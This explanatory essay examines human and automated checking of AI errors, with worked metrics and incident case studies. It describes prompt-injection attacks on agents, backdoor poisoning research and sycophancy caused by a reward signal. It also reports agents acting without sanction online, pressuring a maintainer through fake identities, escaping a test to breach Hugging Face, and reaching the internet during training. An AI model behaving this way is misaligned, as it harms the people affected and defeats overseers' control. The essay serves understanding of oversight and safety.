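# Human Oversight of AI Errors, and Whether AI Can Check AI

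## What does it mean to check an AI system for errors?

Checking an AI system for errors means comparing what the system does with what the people responsible for it intended, and reporting any differences. A radiologist does this when she rereads a scan that software has marked as clear, and a security team does it when it reviews the logs of a program left running overnight. The two main questions in research on the subject are why people do this checking and whether machines, especially other AI systems, can do it for them.

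### Models and agents

A model is a program that learned its behaviour from data. Programmers write the procedure by which it learns, but not the behaviour itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual method, deep learning. A network of simple processing units passes data from layer to layer, and when the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Companies usually combine a model with other software before they sell it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

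An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or browsing the web. Unlike a chatbot that suggests a command for a person to run, an agent runs the command itself. Software around the model gives it a goal and access to the tools, carries out each action the model selects, and returns the result so that the model can select the next action.

When ordinary software such as a payroll program gives a wrong result, a programmer can follow the calculation back to the instruction that caused it. An AI model has code too, but that code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights, and it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that regulators cannot directly analyse or audit AI systems, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training rather than design.

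In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked inside a Claude model while it added 36 and 59, a skill that nobody had programmed into it. They found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match what they had observed. So people can inspect learned behaviour to some degree, and the claim that nobody can audit it is a little too strong if taken literally. But the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could check everyday work that way.

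### What counts as an error

An error is an output or action that departs from what the people responsible for the system intended, whatever the cause. An agent might send a customer's file to the wrong address because it was badly trained, or because an attacker hid an instruction on a web page that the agent read. The two causes need different fixes, but someone checking the agent's work is looking for the same error in both cases.

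Checking an AI system for errors means comparing what it does with what people intended, which may differ from what they wrote down. A specification states what a system is supposed to do, precisely enough to test against, but specifications have gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Checking the robot only against its specified objective would find no error, even though its designer would consider the broken vase one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the work of defining a system's purpose from the work of assessing whether the system works as specified.

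Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or the user intended, which leaves open whose intention counts when the two differ. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the system refuses, the developer would not consider the refusal an error.

Wrong answers, harmful actions and faults that have not yet shown themselves leave a checker in very different positions. A wrong answer, such as an invented court case in a legal brief, usually does its damage when somebody relies on it, so the reader still has a chance to catch it first. A harmful action takes effect directly. If an agent deletes a database, the data may be gone before anyone finds out. Bengio and colleagues warn that agent failures may leave people no opportunity to intervene.

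The hidden fault is the hardest to look for. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault "dormant" until it causes an error. A scheduling program written by an AI agent may handle every date correctly until 29 February. A model may respond well to every request that its testers tried and badly to a wording that none of them thought of. In both cases there is no wrong output to point to yet, so the checker has to find the fault itself or provoke it into showing. (The vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues is finer than everyday usage. They call the cause a fault, the resulting deviation in the system's state an error, and the departure from correct service a failure. Their "failure" comes closest to what people who work with AI ordinarily call an error.)

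### How a checker goes wrong

A checker is any person, program or model that judges whether another system's work contains an error. Examples include a human proofreader, a suite of automated tests, and a second model that reads the first model's answer. To measure a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each piece of work. A miss is an error that the checker lets through, and a false alarm is correct work that it flags.

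Take 100 pieces of work, 10 of them faulty, and an imaginary checker that flags 17:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 8 (caught) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Correct work | 9 (false alarms) | 81 (rightly passed) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the checker wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

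These three numbers describe the same checker but give different impressions of it. Catching 80% of errors sounds good, but the person who follows up the warnings will find that more than half of them are wrong. Precision also depends on how much of the work is faulty to begin with, so where errors are rarer, a larger share of the same checker's warnings will be false. The buyer of the finished work may care instead about the error rate after checking. Of the 83 pieces that passed, 2 are still faulty, or about 2.4%, compared with 10% before the check.

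Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. The checker in the table gets 89 of 100 verdicts right, but a checker that passed everything unread would get 90. A checker that flagged everything would have a perfect catch rate and a precision of 10%. Most checkers can move some way between these extremes by flagging more or less readily, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate or a precision beside it.

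Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which 10 pieces are faulty. That is easy for arithmetic, but for a long legal analysis or a large program it may take an expert days, and experts disagree. Researchers often use questions with known answers or plant faults themselves, but the errors they study this way may differ from the ones that occur naturally. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models both fail. The specialists can then supply the correct answers, while the other participants represent people supervising work that is beyond them. In a trial on two sets of questions, participants who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. However,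 the trial measured correct answers, and a person can get more of those without being good at spotting the model's errors.

### What people can check, and when

Code is the most familiar thing to check, including both the ordinary software around a model and the code that models write. People can read this code line by line, even though they cannot read the model that produced it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. A checker can judge other outputs, such as a translation or a diagnosis, on their merits without knowing how the model produced them. With an agent, the checker can also look at its actions, such as the commands it ran, the messages it sent and the files it changed.

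A transcript records an agent's reasoning, actions and results during one run. The reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, can reveal a plan to cut a corner before the agent acts on it. The experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability* showed that monitoring this reasoning detects misbehaviour better than monitoring actions alone. However, the reasoning is far from complete evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method but concedes that it misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight. The work at Anthropic suggests one reason for caution. On a hard cosine problem, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of that calculation inside the model.

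Finally, a checker can examine the model itself, either by looking at its internal computation, as in the addition example, or by testing it on many inputs to infer how it will behave on others. This is the only way to look for a fault that has not yet appeared in anyone's work.

The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. Before release, developers can take their time testing a system without exposing outsiders to its mistakes, but the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Once the system is in use, a checker can review an action before allowing it. This is the last chance to prevent the harm altogether, but also the most difficult time to check. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that an agent may take too many risky actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. The agent would also need to recognise which actions were risky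 enough to refer to a person, and have something safe to do while it waited.

A checker that reviews a system's actions afterwards can see their consequences and take its time over the transcript. Its findings can be used to fix the system and sometimes to repair the damage, but some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### Approving and supervising

Human oversight means people watching an AI system with the knowledge and authority to correct or stop it. In one common arrangement, which Bengio and colleagues call keeping a human in the loop, people review and approve each action before the system executes it. In another, which some writers call a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.

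Step-by-step approval and supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An action that needs approval waits until the person consents, so inattention causes a delay, whereas a supervised action goes ahead unless the person objects, so inattention can let an error through. Step-by-step approval is therefore probably safer when there are few steps. Over hundreds of requests, though, an approver may start to consent by habit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely.

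Some software developers are already moving from approval to supervision. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a scale of AI adoption published by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. At the third step, where Cherny places Anthropic, development is automated and people manage "by exception", stepping in only when something stands out. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

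Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step tests whether the people in charge understand what the agents produce, and they regard approval without understanding as meaningless. They are arguing for their own remedy, audits in which staff must explain their work to an independent examiner, but the objection follows from the definition of human oversight, which requires both the authority to stop a system and the knowledge of when to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires both in principle. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that it does not specify how deep that understanding must be.

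Scalable oversight is the field of research on supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. It goes back to 2016, when Amodei and colleagues asked how to train a system if thoroughly judging every example of its work is impractical. For example, a person might need hours to inspect a cleaned office properly, so a cleaning robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

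The shift in definition affects what a remedy would have to do. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives both cost and difficulty as reasons for the research, and these call for different remedies. If the problem is cost, a cheap checker would be useful even if it were no better than a competent person. If the work is too difficult for people to judge, the checker has to detect errors that they cannot, and they then need some reason to trust its findings. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

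## Why do AI systems contain errors that testing does not remove?

Developers catch many errors by testing AI systems before release. Others get through because the tests do not measure every kind of mistake developers make, and because attackers look for inputs that no tester tried.

Developers can make mistakes in the ordinary code around the model, in the training data, in the training objective (the measure of success that the model is trained to score well on), or in the servers that run the finished model. Users see only a worse answer and usually cannot tell which of these caused it, and often the developer cannot tell at first either.

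### Mistakes in ordinary code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a model inside conventional software that normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can refer back to why it made each change. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume by deleting this reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made the software delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model kept working, it had less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

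According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in Claude Code got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of both the program's parts and the whole, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change and the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug using Claude Opus 4.7 but not using the older Opus 4.6.

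Developers' instructions to a model can also contain mistakes, even though they are written in plain English. In April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

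### Mistakes in the servers

Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of hardware, and a fault in how a model is run can make its output worse even when the model itself has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The earliest began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in much longer texts. Users got worse answers from these servers. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind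 of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before, so some users got a long run of poor answers.

On 25 August, a wrong setting introduced another fault on servers that use TPUs, a type of chip designed for AI. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

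The remaining fault predated the incident. It was a bug in the compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for the TPUs. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, causing it to sometimes return completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had installed in December 2024 for a different problem happened to hide the bug. In late August, engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause of that earlier problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Avižienis and colleagues would have called it dormant until then. Once the bug was exposed, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether engineers were running debugging tools.

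Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were noticing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores did not fall noticeably. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to bad conversations that users had not reported, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The company concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

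Users found the problem. Their complaints began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in feedback. As the complaints continued and grew in number, Anthropic began investigating late in the month. By 12 September it had corrected the routing and withdrawn the other two changes, although the routing fix took several more days to reach every platform.

### Mistakes in the training objective

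After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer is given scores called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores approximate what the developer wants, and where the two differ, the model can learn a habit that nobody intended.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

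The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A week after the release, OpenAI gave its early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and users' ratings probably made things worse because they sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

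OpenAI's prepared tests, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good. Its A/B test, which compared a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else, had also looked good. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable test results. It relied on the results and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

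By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

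User complaints exposed faults at Anthropic that the tests had missed. At OpenAI, a new reward signal based on user approval helped create the fault. User approval in the A/B test then helped hide it, because the test measured much the same thing as the reward signal. A test that uses the same measure as the training objective is unlikely to reveal that the measure is wrong.

A mistake in the objective can also pass into the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit across several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually found the cause in a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional conversational style that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned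 goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that did not.

The reward applied only to answers in that style, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in other answers. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had to suppress the habit by adding an instruction to Codex, its programming product.

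The goblins did little harm, and such an odd word was easy to search for. A slight bias in medical or financial advice could presumably spread in the same way, but investigators would have no single word to search for.

### What a clean set of tests can show

Suppose a system passes all *n* tests, and the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

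After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 300 in a million at that level of confidence. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Even then, a system that answers hundreds of millions of people could fail hundreds of times a day.

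The rule also depends on two assumptions that the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI violated. The tests have to resemble real use, including the servers, the idle sessions and the other conditions under which people use the product. Anthropic now plans to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The tests also have to recognise a failure when one occurs. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so even a million clean results would have said nothing about it. (Some benchmarks contain faulty tests of their own, which can hide errors or invent them.)

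Models rarely pass every test, so developers look for a fall in the average score, and small falls are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model usually gets 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions right, its score on a fresh set of 500 similar questions will typically differ by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error did at first, can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if it makes every affected answer wrong. To reduce the chance variation to 0.2 points, the developer would need about 40,000 questions.

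Low failure rates matter more in agents, because an agent takes many steps and an error at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

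These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them, and neither is quite true of real agents. An agent that runs its own code and gets an error message can often correct the mistake, so the table is too pessimistic about visible, reversible errors. Failures may also cluster, as they did when Anthropic's servers kept sending the same user's messages to the wrong place. At the same average failure rate, clustering means that more runs have no failures and the affected runs have more of them. The table is most accurate for errors that give no sign when they happen and that the agent cannot undo.

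An agent's ability to recover from errors also makes testing harder. If a test scores only the final result, a fault that the agent usually works around will barely affect the score. That fault may still cause harm later, on a task where the agent can't try again.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The arithmetic so far treats inputs as random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known kind, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person.

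Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a simple explanation in 2014. A classifier might multiply each number in an image by a weight, add up the results, and answer "dog" if the total is above zero. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each number in the image by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each change moves the total by a negligible 0.0001. But the attacker lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the numbers with negative weights, so every change lowers the total. Together the changes lower it by about 15, which may easily be enough to turn a confident "dog" into a confident "not dog".

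If the attacker can change each number by up to ε, the most the total can change is ε multiplied by the sum of the sizes of all the weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, even though each change stays just as small. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but they consist largely of weighted sums and often behave roughly like one over small changes, so the argument approximately applies to them too.

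The example also shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. If a tester changes the same 150,528 numbers by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. The attacker moves the total nearly 400 times as far. A tester could add random noise to thousands of images, find that the classifier's answers never change, and learn almost nothing about how it would withstand an attack.

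Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how a system performs under attack, because it weights each input by how often it appears in the test. A failure that occurs once in a million random inputs hardly affects the average, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it every time. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy will often work on the others. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here, because the attacker's inputs are not a sample from ordinary use.

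### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means planting documents in a model's training text so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

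Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Since larger models train on more text, this suggested that they would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They used a mild backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

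The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore point out that typical evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor. Testers would find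 this one only by guessing the trigger or coming across it by chance.

Souly and colleagues found that a larger training set does not by itself protect a model from backdoors, but their study does not show that anyone can corrupt a commercial product with 250 web pages. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that companies add afterwards, and they call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours they studied were also simple, and a backdoor that makes an agent sabotage a particular kind of task might need more documents.

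### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the model alone and hides instructions in something that it will read while it works. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or emails it needs as one stretch of text, and it may follow an instruction from any part of it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a company that has a model score job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes his work under that name.)

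Injected text can cause an agent to take actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contained a malicious email, and the agent followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A model that OpenAI had trained to look for such weaknesses found this attack, and OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent.

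Weaknesses of this kind have also reached products on the market, including two whose makers had tested them for safety. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites a web page whose hidden text directed Perplexity's Comet agent to go to a user's banking site and extract login details. It also cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain a user's files by sending an email.

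David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C considers these measures worth taking, but they only make an attack harder.

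He concluded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared the problem to scams on the web and wrote that it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic had said in November that no browser agent is immune, and that even a 1% success rate for attackers is a meaningful risk.

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten, and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, about 38% would have succeeded within ten and more than 99% within 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because the model resisted some of the attacks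 almost every time.

Resistance to prompt injection improved considerably in 2026. In July, Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attackers succeeded against the new Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a test in Anthropic's own documentation in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

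That zero depends on two extra layers of software, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That limit assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers will change their methods once they know what fails.

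Results also vary from one setting to another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A zero success rate in one coding test also does not guarantee zero in another. VentureBeat reported that 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, though the two tests may not be directly comparable.

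Schneier, a security researcher, concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. This fits both the warnings of 2025 and the better results of 2026. The remaining risk may be acceptable for an agent that looks up train times, but not for one that can move money in response to a stranger's email.

### How far the comparison with ordinary software goes

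All software has bugs, yet people use it to bank, fly and run hospitals. One could reasonably conclude that AI needs no special treatment, and some of the cases support this. Anthropic's routing error, for example, was an ordinary engineering fault that the company's engineers dealt with by ordinary methods once they knew where to look.

Many of the safeguards that make ordinary software tolerable also work for AI systems. A developer can release a change to a few users first, keep the old version ready, record what the system does, and take complaints seriously. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the sycophantic model once it had decided to. Limits on what a program may do carry over especially well because they do not rely on the model's judgment. David C recommends safeguards of this kind and passes on the rule that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges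 than that party has. An agent that reads emails from strangers could then access only what a stranger could.

The usual way of repairing software works less well for AI systems, because a learned behaviour has no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. The developer can retrain the model, filter its training data or add an instruction, but each of these may affect behaviour that was fine before. For example, Anthropic found that instructing Claude Code to write shorter messages made it worse at programming.

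Developers also learn less from testing a model than from testing an ordinary program. If a calendar program handles a few well-chosen dates correctly, it will probably handle others too, because the same instructions process them all and a programmer can read those instructions. For small, critical programs, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. A model's success on one wording of a question is weaker evidence that it will succeed on another, and the model may answer the same wording differently on another day.

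The history of SQL injection further weakens the reassuring comparison. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but David C dates its peak to around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of their owners had protected them. Society coped after a decade of breaches, largely by adopting a remedy that removes the underlying problem. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time without a complete remedy. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model at all where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

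## Why should people check AI systems for now?

The argument for having people check AI systems has four premises:

1. AI systems will go on making errors after their developers have tested them.
2. Some of these errors are costly or impossible to undo.
3. To prevent the damage, a checker must be able to recognise the errors, must fail in different ways from the system it checks, and must have the authority to stop that system.
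4. At present, people meet these conditions better than machines do.

If all four are true, people should check AI systems for now, at least where an error could do serious damage. The claim that people do better than machines needs the most qualification.

### How well the premises hold up

The faults that got past testing at Anthropic and OpenAI support the claim that errors will remain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Human employees make errors too, but an AI system can repeat the same error in a million conversations on the same day.

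On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and some of the agents had begun acting against real people and organisations. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) summarises AISI's findings. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent did something on the live internet that nobody had sanctioned. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several of the attempts had failed because of human vigilance, not because of any reliable technical barrier.

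Harmful errors can also be more mundane. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Most errors cost far less than these, so the argument does not justify checking everything. The expected saving from a check is the share of work that is faulty, times the share of faults the checker catches, times the loss that catching one prevents. A check is worthwhile when this saving exceeds its cost, including time spent on false alarms. If 1% of the work is faulty, a reviewer catches 60% of the faults, and each check takes $6 of the reviewer's time, checking is worthwhile only when catching an error saves more than $1,000. This is true of most large payments but not of most meeting summaries. An automated check that catches only 30% of the faults but costs 6 cents is worthwhile once catching an error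 saves more than $20, so a checker that misses more faults can still be worth using on much more of the work.

The conditions for a good checker are reasonable, but a single checker does not have to meet all of them. AISI's security team noticed odd data transfers before anyone knew what the agents had done. OpenAI deliberately divides the job between software that recognises problems and people with the authority to act on them. In September 2026 one of its models exploited a network misconfiguration during training and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's automated monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

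A checker is more useful if it fails differently from the system it checks. A checker that catches 90% of the faults researchers plant might catch only 40% of the faults a system makes if it shares that system's blind spots. If the system gets 1% of its work wrong, 0.6% will then still be wrong after the check, rather than the 0.1% that the published 90% catch rate would suggest.

A checker's authority is easy to overlook because it depends on the organisation, not on the checker's skill. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about supervising the agents that write their code. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve a model for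 temporary use before an audit was complete, but no named role could then withdraw the model. The companies may well have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

Some of the best evidence that people check AI systems better than AI does comes from the investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates models for safety risks, and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They judged these agents to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt,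 wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

However, Greenblatt and his colleagues were specialists giving their impressions without a controlled comparison. Ordinary reviewers have less expertise and less time, and in experiments they miss many errors. They may also make the same mistakes as the system. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a coding agent submits its work with its own account of what it did and why, and that even a sharp reviewer tends to accept that account. Some reviewers use AI instead of doing the review themselves. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report that several contractors who graded OpenAI models' answers for the company lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

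Better measurements could settle whether people need to check AI systems, but few exist. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use, and often no ground truth to compare their outputs with. Without these, nobody can show that an automated checker is good enough to work alone in a given job, or that the people doing the job are good enough.

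This evidence better supports a more cautious premise, that where errors are serious, people should keep checking until somebody has shown that a machine can do the checking alone. That standard seems right for an agent that moves money but excessive for one that tidies meeting notes.

### What "for now" means

People give several reasons for wanting a human checker. Better technology would remove some of them, but others would remain even if an automated checker flagged every departure from what the responsible people intended and never raised a false alarm.

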